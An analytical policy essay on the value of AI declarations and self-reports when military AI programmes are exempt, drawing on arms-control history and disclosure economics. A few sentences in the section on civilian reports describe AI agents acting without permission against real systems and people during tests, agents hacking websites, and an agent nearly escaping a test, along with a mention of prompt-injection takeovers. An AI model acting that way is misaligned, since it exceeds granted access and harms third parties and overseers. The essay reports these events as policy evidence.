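# What AI self-reporting is worth when military programmes stay secret

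## AI self-reporting with a military gap: the arguments on both sides

In AI self-reporting, states and companies report to others on the AI they develop and run. A declaration is a formal self-report made under an agreement. Some agreements rely almost entirely on report-and-review, in which parties report on themselves and others examine the reports, with few or no inspections. Nuclear, chemical, biological and climate agreements all use declarations in some form, and several proposals would extend them to AI.

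States are unlikely to include their military AI in such reports. An agreement may allow them to leave it out, or they may breach the agreement by doing so. Governments disagree about what the reports are still worth without it.

### What a declaration could contain

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, proposes that major AI companies and cloud providers declare which large clusters of AI chips they own and their large-scale uses of them. A large cluster has thousands of high-end chips, and a large-scale use occupies that many for several months. The declaration of ownership would be an inventory of compute, the computing capacity that trains and runs AI systems. The declaration of use would be much more detailed, covering model weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished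 model), training code, training data and records of how people used the model. Because these are a developer's most valuable secrets, the verifier would examine them only through protective technology, such as a secured computer that takes in the files and outputs little more than a verdict on compliance.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for AI counterparts to 24 tools used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. One counterpart is a confidential report listing the chips, processors, memory, storage, networking and cooling in a data centre. Krawec rates its feasibility as low because no existing body could demand it. Krawec considers voluntary reports more feasible, since developers could add summaries of compute use, known cases of misuse, external audits and the results of red-teaming (deliberate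 attempts to make a system misbehave) to the documents they already publish with new models.

States could also report incidents to each other. After their September 2026 summit, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for doing so. The analyst Paul Triolo, in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, points out that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and then a shared threshold for telling the other side. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes the arrangement as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that reduces secrecy between rivals without limiting what they may have. The arrangement includes no means of verification or enforcement.

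### Why military work stays out

Armed forces keep much of their AI work secret because of the advantages it promises. Lonergan lists intelligence analysis, targeting recommendations, command and control, and autonomous manoeuvre among them. A state that described its systems for these tasks would tell a rival what to expect and perhaps how to defeat them. According to *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026), states have strategic reasons to hide even the tasks they set their models and the standards they use to judge them.

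States could disclose where their data centres are more easily than what the chips inside are doing. Baker and colleagues concede that an adversary could use a list of data centres as a list of targets, but they point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

Negotiators also have reason to leave out military AI, because including it could delay civilian rules. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed an international organisation that would certify how well states oversee civilian AI. They excluded military AI because arms control is slow and often fails, and wanted states to pursue arms control in parallel.

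Where the military exemption begins depends on how the rules are drafted. Trager and colleagues treat all AI as civilian unless it is built under the direct authority of the state for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work. The European Union's AI Act excludes systems placed on the market exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. Both sets of rules would still cover a general-purpose model that a company trains for the open market and also sells to a defence ministry, but they might not cover a version that the ministry then adapts for itself.

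### Exempt or concealed, incorrect or incomplete

An exempt programme is military activity that the agreement allows a party to leave undeclared, while a concealed programme is activity that the party had to declare but did not. Nuclear history has examples of both. Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the Non-Proliferation Treaty permits five states to keep their nuclear weapons, while Iraq, which had no such permission, came close to building one despite inspections.

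Omitting an exempt programme and concealing one that should have been declared can look identical from outside, since neither appears in the report, but only concealment breaks a rule. A rival that discovers an exempt programme therefore learns something about the party's strength but nothing about its honesty. The draft treaty *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would create a duty to declare by requiring each state to report the amount and location of its large concentrations of advanced hardware. Another draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), forbids each party to develop artificial superintelligence "by any means", so a secret army project to build it would be a plain breach.

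Exemptions are common in existing law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found defence carve-outs across its sample and left defence rules out of its count, partly because governments often do not publish them. Nobody reading the public record can tell an unpublished rule from one that does not exist, or an enormous exempt programme from no programme at all.

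A report can also be incorrect or incomplete. It is incorrect if something it declares is false, for example if a company gives the wrong number of chips for a listed data centre. It is incomplete if it leaves out something that had to be declared, such as a second data centre. Because completeness depends on what the rules require, a state with a large exempt programme can submit a report that is correct and legally complete but describes only a fraction of its AI.

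### What a verifier would have to establish

Baker and colleagues split compliance checking into four subgoals, two about declared uses of compute and two about undeclared ones. If declared uses comply with the rules and there are no undeclared uses, then every large use complies. The right-hand column below shows what happens to each subgoal when the agreement exempts military activity.

| Subgoal | What the verifier must establish | With a military exemption |
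|---|---|---|
| 1.A | Declared uses of compute took place as declared | Survives for civilian uses |
| 1.B | Those uses have the properties that the rules require | Survives for civilian uses |
| 2.A | Declared clusters had no large undeclared uses | Survives only if the armed forces may not use declared clusters in secret |
| 2.B | There are no large undeclared clusters that could serve for violations | Falls away, because an undeclared cluster may be a lawful military one |

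The loss of 2.B is more serious than one subgoal in four suggests. Baker and colleagues reason that a party that wants to cheat will choose the route where it is least likely to be caught, so the whole system is roughly as strong as its weakest subgoal. If military sites are exempt, the obvious route is to call a site military. A verifier could test that label only by looking inside, which the exemption is meant to prevent. Subgoal 2.A can fail in the same way where a commercial data centre also runs classified work, because unexplained chip time may be a violation or a defence contract.

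Narrower claims can still be verified. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier can skip some subgoals when the aim is only to confirm how a party used particular compute. A developer could still prove how it trained a given model and that the model passed certain tests, even though its government could not prove that nobody in the country had trained a more dangerous one.

### The arguments for partial reports

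The simplest argument for self-reporting with a military gap is that it still opens civilian work to view. The companies that train the most capable models have to report, so regulators and other states can see most of the frontier and act on the dangers there. Trager and colleagues make this case, citing an estimate that US firms invested about $47 billion in AI in 2022, against about $3 billion from the US government. The argument holds as long as the frontier stays civilian, which is disputed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that the major AI projects of the future will involve states. Civilian reports cover less as a state draws its leading companies further into military work.

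A second benefit is that self-reporting can make violations easier to prove. Suppose a state signs a list of its data centres and a rival later finds one that is not on it. The omission is then a documented violation, and the rival need not show what the chips inside were doing. This reasoning comes from nuclear safeguards. Baker and colleagues apply a similar idea to AI, suggesting that an agreement could define refusal to cooperate with a verifier as a procedural violation, even where nobody has caught the party doing anything worse. The compute-cap draft also ties self-reporting to the detection of secret facilities. The benefit arises only if the state had a duty to declare the site and somebody finds it, and a military exemption removes that duty.

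Intelligence agencies may benefit even from a list they do not trust, because it gives them a declared baseline of normal activity to compare with other evidence. They can then focus their national technical means (a state's own satellites, sensors and other remote methods) on sites that are not listed, and an undeclared building that draws a lot of power will attract attention. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue similarly in *How to Catch a GPU* that most existing AI capacity would enter a control system through declarations at the start, and detection would then concentrate on what is still hidden. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) cites a nuclear precedent, the IAEA's routine use of satellite images to evaluate what states tell it. Jeannette Chu, a former US export control attaché in Beijing, has made a related point about talks. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue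 serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports her view that dialogue lets Washington see China's successes and failures in AI.

The baseline argument works only if agencies can detect facilities themselves. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or some 10,000 H100-equivalents (an H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip). A military exemption weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it. An unlisted building still stands out, but it may be legally exempt, and the agency has to work out whether it is.

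The remaining argument is that modest reporting duties make disclosure a habit. Ministries and companies set up procedures for it, familiarity and precedent lower the resistance to disclosing more, and the parties can then widen the duties, perhaps as far as the armed forces. Trager and colleagues expect civilian AI rules to serve as a testing ground for military ones, and Krawec sees voluntary reporting by developers as a way of building norms. The evidence comes from nuclear arms control, where Baker finds that all the strongest verification systems followed weaker ones, and that Washington and Moscow accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones.

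That record is encouraging, but it covers only the systems that grew, so it gives little indication of how many weak ones stayed weak. Baker also says Iraq's near success drove governments to strengthen non-proliferation checks, so alarm explains the growth at least as well as habit does. The argument therefore depends on the parties coming to want more disclosure and not treating the first agreement's limits as final.

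### The arguments against

Critics fear that self-reporting would create false assurance, meaning more confidence in a party's restraint than its reports justify. If a country's civilian reports arrive on time and check out, others may come to trust the country as a whole, then watch it less closely or delay their own precautions. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of devices that would monitor AI chips, comes closest to making this argument about AI. It warns that checks on selected data centres cannot show what happens elsewhere or in wholly secret facilities, and that checking government or military projects could matter more than checking commercial ones. Its warning is about what the checks cover, and the claim that others would become less vigilant is an inference from older regimes.

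Baker's nuclear history gives some support to the argument that reports omitting military programmes create false assurance. A system designed around declared facilities repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, although the weapon programmes behind them all came to light or ended before they produced a weapon. The argument depends on readers mistaking a partial report for a complete one. Baker also assumes that experts scrutinise high-stakes systems closely enough that they will usually notice a weak one. If so, false assurance should be less of a concern for governments with large intelligence services than for legislatures, the press and smaller states, which have little information besides the report.

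The other objection is that a partial agreement legitimises what it leaves out. By writing an exemption into the text, the parties accept secrecy that was previously just unregulated. A government can then answer questions about it by pointing to the clause, and anyone who wants to close the gap must reopen a settled bargain. No named proponent appears to have made this objection, for AI or for any other regime, and it deserves less weight than the others until someone shows the effect in practice. It also assumes that governments would have come under pressure over the secrecy without the clause, which is doubtful for military AI given how little states disclose anyway. Trager and colleagues expect the reverse, that civilian safety rules will become a de facto standard for military systems.

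The distinction between exempt and concealed sites is important because no single facility can support both the argument from documented violations and the objection about legitimacy. The first applies only to sites that a party had to declare, and the second only to sites that it did not have to declare.

Asking the same questions of each past agreement can show which of these conditions hold in practice. Was the military part exempt, or did the party have to declare it? Did anyone check the report, and could they look beyond the places it listed? What did the report reveal that others did not already know? Did others respond by pressing for answers, redirecting their intelligence services, strengthening the rules, or becoming less vigilant?

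## What governments and companies disclose about AI today

Most official information about advanced AI comes from the companies that build it. They report to the public, regulators and government testers under both voluntary and binding rules. Governments publish far less about the AI they use. The United States and China have only recently begun to discuss what they might tell each other.

### Five reporting schemes and their military gaps

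The most familiar disclosure is the system card, which a developer publishes with a new model. It usually describes the model's results on capability tests, how testers got it to misbehave, and the safeguards added before release. System cards began as a voluntary practice, and companies still choose most of their contents. No rule stops the cards from covering military use, but *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* points to commercial and contractual pressure on developers not to disclose failures or limits on deployment in classified settings.

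The G7 group of large democracies has tried to make such reports comparable. In 2023 its Hiroshima Process produced a code of conduct for developers of the most advanced AI systems. Since February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has invited developers to answer a common questionnaire about how they follow the code. It publishes their answers. Participation is voluntary, so a company can leave out its defence work without breaking any rule.

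The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models (models that can perform many different tasks) to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to the companies that build on their models, and publish a summary of the training content. The Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of those models must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. Much of this material goes to the EU's AI Office and not to the public, so a foreign government sees little of it. The Act does not cover exclusively military systems.

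California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers must publish a transparency report with each new model. They may include it in the system card, so a once voluntary document now has some legal weight. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. A developer may redact what it publishes to protect US national security, and the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

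Some developers have also agreed to let specialists at the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release. Testers may see more than the public does, including how a model behaves with its safeguards switched off, but they do not publish everything they find. These arrangements cover models intended for the market, so they exclude a version built only for a defence ministry unless a government decides to test it privately.

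Elsewhere, binding duties on developers are rare. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, published in August 2026, surveys rules on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting in the EU and nineteen countries that host no frontier developer. Sixteen jurisdictions addressed at least three of those subjects, but only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required model developers to have their models evaluated.

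The researchers recorded a rule's absence as confirmed only after they had searched all the relevant official sources and an outside expert had reviewed the results without pointing to a rule they had missed. That method cannot work for unpublished military rules, so the survey leaves out defence, even for France, India, Israel and the United Kingdom, which have substantial armed forces.

### Military AI at the United Nations and in Spain

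General Assembly resolution 79/325, which established the UN's scientific panel on AI in August 2025, similarly limits the panel's work to the non-military domain. The panel's 40 experts assess existing research and do not collect declarations from states, so a wider mandate would have let them assess what is already public about military AI but would not have revealed secret programmes.

Governments discuss that subject at separate summits on responsible AI in the military domain. The third, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, produced a declaration with principles on human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessment and testing. The declaration also encouraged states to share information about how they oversee military AI, where consistent with national security. This was a modest form of self-reporting, since a state could describe its review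 procedures without mentioning any particular system.

Of the 85 countries that attended the summit, 35 signed. The United States and China declined. The United States had endorsed the document from the previous summit, in Seoul in 2024, so it was now willing to commit to less than before.

### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

The two governments have made more progress in direct talks. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. The American side proposed that the countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, though Bessent did not explain how this would work. Lonergan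 quotes him describing the aim as "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the world's two leading AI powers.

An incident channel would provide only narrow transparency. A government would use it to tell the other government about a particular event, probably after something had gone wrong. It would not have to describe the models it was building, the chips it owned or its military work.

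Trump and Xi approved the plan at their Washington summit a few days later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which are nearly identical. Both provide for a dialogue on risks and benefits and for a bilateral channel for incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, and China's State Council said it would take place in November. The most visible difference is that the American text refers to "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred name for AI.

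The announcements do not define "incident". In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the term covers a stolen model, a computer intrusion that used AI, or a market crash, and who would answer at each end of the channel. The published wording does not exempt military systems, but without a definition each government can decide for itself that an accident with a military model is not reportable. A lack of reports would therefore be poor evidence that nothing had happened.

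Some people close to the talks want firmer rules. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, reported that negotiators had been short of time in September and planned to take up specific problems in November. It called for the two sides to agree on how to grade risks, which incidents to report and how quickly, and what information to share. It also called for consequences for a party that failed to report. Reporting, which is now voluntary, would become an obligation, and a government that hid an incident would be breaching it.

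Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told the Straits Times that the channel could work without strategic trust because both countries share vulnerabilities. In his view, named contacts and agreed procedures would help officials establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. One reason for doubt is that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Manoj Harjani, of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, also questioned whether the two sides would use the channel effectively. The newspaper noted that the plan left out private companies, although a company would often be the first to know that its model had caused an incident.

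On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to share "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" in their next exchange, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Each side would describe its methods but not necessarily disclose any results. A government can explain how it tests a model for help with biological weapons without revealing how well any model did.

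The two sides then settled on 27 November for the meeting, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Three days before that date, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the meeting as scheduled for November. It is unclear whether it went ahead.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and reached the year's only reported US-China understanding on military AI. Bessent described it to CNBC the next day. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, in The Straits Times, quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He also said both sides agreed that "no major military operation" should begin without human involvement. The first version would cover every military decision an AI system makes, down to a single drone strike, while the second would cover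 only large operations. Bessent did not say which version the leaders had accepted.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding between the two leaders did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes China's state news agency, which reported Xi as saying that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control". The quoted passage does not mention military decisions. The public evidence for the military commitment is therefore mainly one American official's account. The two countries' 2024 agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons is better documented, because the White House included it in its published account of that year's summit.

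Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the new understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. Monitoring would be difficult even with goodwill. Satellite images can show a missile launcher, but not whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or approved it automatically. An inspector would need records from inside the command system, which armed forces guard closely. The word "involved" is also weak, because it would cover an officer who approved every recommendation without thought. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on what the machine recommends.

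### One model with a public card and a defence customer

Suppose a company releases a model with a detailed system card and also supplies the model to a defence ministry. An analyst in a rival state reads the card to learn what the ministry has acquired.

The analyst can learn a good deal about the underlying model. According to the twenty-jurisdiction survey, a model gets its capabilities from training, and every system built on it inherits them. If the model did well in tests of finding software flaws or translating a particular language, the ministry can probably use those abilities. The military version may also have inherited the model's weaknesses. Many cards report how often testers could take control of a model by hiding instructions in a document it was reading, and an adversary might try the same trick on the military version.

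The analyst could learn some of this without the card by paying for access to the commercial model. The card is most useful where the developer ran tests that a customer cannot, such as tests with the safeguards removed.

The analyst learns much less about what the ministry did with the model after buying it. Engineers may have fine-tuned it, which means training it further on a narrower set of data. If the data were classified, the military version may contain information about weapons and enemy units that no public test covered. Fine-tuning can also change how readily a model refuses requests. When Anthropic announced its Claude Gov models for US national-security customers in June 2025, it said they refused less often when working with classified information. An analyst who relied on the public card could therefore be badly wrong about the military version's safeguards.

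The analyst also doesn't know how the ministry has integrated the model. The ministry could use the same model to summarise maintenance records or to recommend targets, and a rival would view those uses very differently. To judge the danger, the analyst would need to know which sensors and databases feed the model, which weapons or staff receive its output, and who can overrule it. Anyone monitoring the November understanding would need the same facts.

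The card also doesn't show whether a ministry runs the model for fifty analysts or for an entire army. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* adds that secrecy makes it hard to assess how far different states depend on the same few models. If several armed forces have built on one model, a single flaw could affect them all at once, and the public card would not show this shared risk.

The analyst is in a worse position if the government trains a model itself, as the table shows.

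| What the rival wants to know | Commercial model also supplied to a ministry | Model that a government trains itself |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model exist? | Yes, the company has announced it | Perhaps unknown |
| What can it do? | Test results for the public version | No published results |
| Where does it fail? | Failures that the developer found and disclosed, plus any that the rival finds by using the public version | No published failures and no public version to test |
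| What classified data has it learned from? | Unknown | Unknown, and such data may have been part of its training from the start |
| What is it connected to, and who can overrule it? | Unknown | Unknown |
| How widely do the armed forces use it? | Unknown, though a published contract may give a price | Unknown |

None of the five reporting schemes would fill the gaps in the right-hand column. A government that trains a model for its own army has no product to launch, so it has no reason to publish a card. The EU's exclusion would cover the model, and any official testers would work for the same state that built it. A declaration of computing capacity might reveal the data centre, but only if it included military sites. How much a rival learns about military AI from civilian reporting therefore depends on whether armed forces keep buying commercial models.

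*The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* proposes redacted system cards for sensitive government uses, which would disclose relevant properties of a model without compromising national security. A ministry might state, for example, that its model differs from the public version and passed certain safety tests. Legislators and allies could find that useful, particularly if someone they trusted had seen the full card, but a rival would have no way to check it. Published research offers little further information. The paper's review screened almost 80,000 research records, mostly by title and abstract, and identified only 12 papers on evaluating AI for foreign-policy work.

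### Who uses civilian reports, and for which risks

The case for civilian transparency is strongest for dangers that begin with commercial models. The main ones are help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably correct a system or shut it down. A criminal could use a commercial model to attack a hospital whether or not any army has a secret model. To prevent this, regulators need information about the commercial model, which they can get without asking the armed forces.

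Recent reports on loss of control have been particularly valuable. In July 2026, according to the twenty-jurisdiction survey, the UK AI Security Institute and two leading developers each published accounts of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) acting without permission against real systems and people during tests. The institute recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs. Outsiders could not have compiled that figure, because the events happened in the institute's own tests.

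Researchers and policy analysts used such disclosures within months. The survey cites the July accounts in discussing whether developers should have separate legal duties for their models. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche argued that a US-China hotline could help in such cases. If agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, he wrote, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A company's report on a civilian failure therefore strengthened the argument for a measure that could prevent a military crisis.

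There is less evidence that the reports restrain developers. Almost every evaluation body in the survey lacks the power to act on what it finds. Incident rules also miss some warnings. According to a comparison described in the survey, the EU and Californian rules contain no duty to report near misses and no way to combine related incidents that are each too minor to report. Under these rules, an agent that almost escaped from a test ten times might never appear in an official incident report.

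Civilian reports provide little information about the dangers specific to military use, such as a commander who trusts a faulty recommendation or a system that misreads an opponent's movements in a crisis. They can show that a commercial model makes a certain kind of mistake, which is a reason to ask whether military versions make it too. Only the armed forces that use those versions can answer that question, and no current scheme requires them to do so.

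## What an outsider can infer from a partial report

An outsider reading a civilian AI report knows that the military part is missing and has to decide what to infer from the gap. Economists have a theory about such gaps, developed for sellers who know more about a product than their customers do. It predicts that, under certain conditions, customers can infer from a seller's silence that the withheld information is unfavourable. A military exemption removes several of those conditions.

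### Why silence normally counts as bad news

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) explains the argument with a seller of boxed apples. Customers can tell from the size of a box that it holds between zero and 100 apples, and they know the seller knows the exact number. The seller may reveal as little as they like but may not lie, because anyone can count the apples after the sale.

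If the seller says nothing, customers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have said "at least three" and charged more. Likewise, "at least six" must mean exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. Customers therefore assume the fewest apples consistent with the seller's statement, and the seller does best to give the true number.

An invented example applies the reasoning to governments. Suppose five governments have military AI programmes that use 0, 10,000, 20,000, 30,000 and 40,000 chips. Each wants others to think its programme is small, and each can prove its figure without any drawback. Outsiders know the five sizes but not which government has which.

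1. If every government stays silent, the best estimate for each is the average, 20,000 chips. The governments with 0 and 10,000 look worse than they are, so they publish their figures.
2. The three silent governments now have an average of 30,000, so the one with 20,000 publishes.
3. The last two have an average of 35,000, so the one with 30,000 publishes.
4. Only the government with 40,000 chips is still silent, and its silence reveals its figure.

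Economists call this process unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a more general version, in which a salesman has several pieces of data and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. The salesman can always disclose everything and get the response the truth would bring, so he will never choose a report that leaves the buyer with too low an estimate. A rational buyer's estimates must also be right on average, so if none is too low, none can be too high, and the salesman gains nothing by concealing data.

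Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". His model also has an outcome in which the buyer ignores every report and the salesman discloses nothing useful. He rules it out by requiring the buyer to respond sensibly to whatever the salesman reports. That outcome is harder to rule out for international declarations, because a government that expects nobody to read its declaration has little reason to disclose more than it must.

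Grossman's result implies that a law requiring disclosure adds nothing to a law against lying where customers can check every statement for free. If the same were true of military AI, an agreement would only need to punish false statements, not require declarations.

Military AI doesn't meet the conditions, however. Buyers in these models know what the seller wants them to believe, whereas a government may want to look weak to avoid alarming a rival or strong to deter one. Outsiders who do not know which it prefers cannot tell what it is withholding. Milgrom also concedes that he assumes an extreme form of verification, in which the buyer can check even a statement such as "I have reported everything I know." Such a buyer could confirm that a report was complete as well as correct, but completeness is usually much harder to establish.

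### How a lawful exemption stops the process

Suppose the five governments now sign an agreement that exempts military chips. All five leave the military line of the form blank, as the rules allow. Each would do so whatever the size of its programme, so the best estimate for each government stays at 20,000.

The government with no programme would still like to distinguish itself from the others. It could volunteer a figure of zero, but it would have to prove it. An inspector who is shown one empty building cannot rule out a full one elsewhere, so the government would have to open every site that could hold the chips, including bases with secrets unrelated to AI. Unravelling starts with the government that has the best news, which here is the one with no programme, and it cannot prove that it has none.

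Later work on disclosure describes the problem in general terms. According to *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023), unravelling breaks down when some senders have no message that separates them from all the others. A common theme in the research, according to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), is that unravelling fails when outsiders are unsure how much evidence a sender has and the sender cannot prove a lack of evidence. An outsider cannot count everything a country has in the way that Grossman's customer can empty the box and count its contents.

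Disclosure can also do a government more harm than silence. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) studies people who observe a changing situation and can pay to certify how recent their observations are. Only those with fresh observations pay, while the rest stay silent, and any cost at all prevents full disclosure. Governments that disclosed would lose secrecy. If publishing hurt each of the five governments more than an overestimate of 20,000 chips did, none would publish, even if outsiders could check every figure perfectly.

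A duty to declare military chips would make silence more informative. A government without a programme would write "zero", so a blank would stand out, and a government with a programme would have to admit it or lie. Outsiders still could not tell a false zero from a true one until somebody found the chips.

Grossman offers a partial remedy for claims that are too expensive to check. A car buyer may be unable to judge how well an engine was built, but anyone can see when the car breaks down, so the manufacturer can offer a warranty against breakdowns. Bad cars break down more often, so in Grossman's model buyers are suspicious of a seller who offers less than full cover. A government could agree to a penalty if anyone found a large undeclared data centre, and a government that was hiding one would be reluctant to agree. An exemption for military sites weakens this remedy too, because the penalty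 could not cover them.

In one version of Milgrom's model, a buyer can take in only a few of a salesman's facts. The salesman picks the most favourable ones, and the buyer correctly assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. Readers of a company's system card could treat missing test results the same way if they knew which tests the company had run. They should be more cautious about assuming that missing results from classified work are poor, because a company may have to withhold those whether they are good or bad.

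### When the silent party may have nothing to report

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would affect the share price but not the company's future earnings. He thought the reasons for withholding information that could change those earnings were obvious. Figures on military AI resemble the second kind, since publishing them could change what a rival does.

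One of Dye's explanations for the harder case is that investors do not know whether the manager has any information. A silent manager may have nothing to report, so investors cannot treat silence as the worst possible news. Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) call this a "benefit of doubt". Because of it, some managers with poor news stay silent too.

A government might have a similar excuse if it had never counted the chips that its armed forces and contractors use. Suppose there is no exemption, the five programme sizes are equally likely, and each government has a 50% chance of not having counted. Governments that have counted 0, 10,000 or 20,000 chips publish. Those that have counted 30,000 or 40,000 stay silent, as do all those that have not counted. The silent governments' programmes average about 24,000 chips.

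Unravelling stops at that point. A government with 20,000 chips would rather disclose its count than be thought to have 24,000, while one with 30,000 would rather stay silent. Silence still raises the estimate, but only from 20,000 to 24,000. If silence had no innocent explanation, it would have raised the estimate to 40,000.

Outside evidence can lead some of the silent governments to disclose what they know. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, consider investors who learn bad news independently of managers. Managers who then disclose that the news is not as bad as investors feared reveal that they had been withholding information.

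The same can happen in the example if satellite images show that a silent government must have at least 20,000 chips. Outsiders' estimate for a government that still says nothing then rises to 32,500. A government that has counted 30,000 and previously preferred silence now does better to publish, while one that has counted 40,000 still stays silent.

Intelligence can therefore increase voluntary disclosure as well as verify it. The effect is probably weaker under an exemption, because the rules allow a government to withhold what it knows without claiming ignorance.

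### How a declaration can sharpen other evidence

Even when its blank lines reveal nothing, a declaration can still serve as a baseline for other evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much that is worth. It is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A 30% chance is the same as odds of 3 to 7. The rule is:

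posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after seeing it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that a state has a large hidden AI programme. Satellites then detect a heavy, unexplained electrical load. In this invented example, such loads turn up in 70% of states with a programme and 40% of states without one, where the cause might be a new factory or a commercial data centre. The likelihood ratio is 70/40, or 1.75, so the odds of a programme rise from 3/7 to 0.75, which is a chance of about 43%.

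Now suppose every state has declared its civilian data centres and their power use. The declarations explain most of the innocent loads, so unexplained loads appear in only 10% of states without a programme. The rate also falls in states with a programme, but only to 60%, because only some of their unexplained loads were innocent. The likelihood ratio rises to 6, so the same sighting now raises the analyst's estimate from 30% to 72%.

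The table applies these rates to 100 such states, of which 30 have a programme.

| | No declaration | Civilian declaration |
|---|---|---|
| States with a programme and an unexplained load | 21 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| States with no programme but an unexplained load | 28 of 70 | 7 of 70 |
| Likelihood ratio of a sighting | 1.75 | 6 |
| Chance of a programme after a sighting | 43% | 72% |
| Likelihood ratio when no load is seen | 0.50 | 0.44 |
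| Chance of a programme when no load is seen | 18% | 16% |

The declaration helps the analyst separate suspicious states from innocent ones more accurately. It does not change how many programmes exist, and the analyst's average estimate across the 100 states is 30% in both columns. With the declaration, the analyst investigates 25 states and finds 18 programmes, instead of having to investigate 49 to find 21. That would greatly help an agency with few satellites and specialists.

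The declaration also has a drawback, because it raises the number of programmes with no unexplained load from 9 to 12. Without it, the analyst would have investigated an innocent load in the three extra states and might have found the programme by chance. When the analyst sees no unexplained load, the declaration lowers the estimate only from 18% to 16%. A civilian declaration is therefore much better at strengthening suspicion than at reducing it.

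These results depend on the declarations being accurate. If states with programmes could pass off many of their military sites as civilian, unexplained loads might turn up in only 30% of those states. A sighting would then raise the chance of a programme to 56%, and finding none would lower it only to 25%. The analyst would learn less from an empty search than with no declaration. To prevent this, somebody has to check whether the listed sites are civilian, much as nuclear inspectors compared North Korea's declaration with their own samples.

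The results also assume that most innocent loads are civilian. Armed forces run ordinary data centres for pay, logistics and medical records, and a military exemption would cover those too. If these centres kept the rate of unexplained loads at 30% in states without a large AI programme, a sighting would raise the chance of such a programme to only 46%, compared with 43% without any declaration. The baseline argument is therefore strongest in countries where the armed forces have few large data centres.

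### The arithmetic of false assurance

Suppose the same state files a civilian report, inspectors confirm that everything in it is correct, and the analyst has no other evidence. If the agreement exempts military work, a state with a hidden programme can file such a report as easily as a state without one. The report is then equally likely in either case (a likelihood ratio of 1), so the analyst's estimate of the chance of a programme should stay at 30%. Milgrom calls this kind of signal neutral news.

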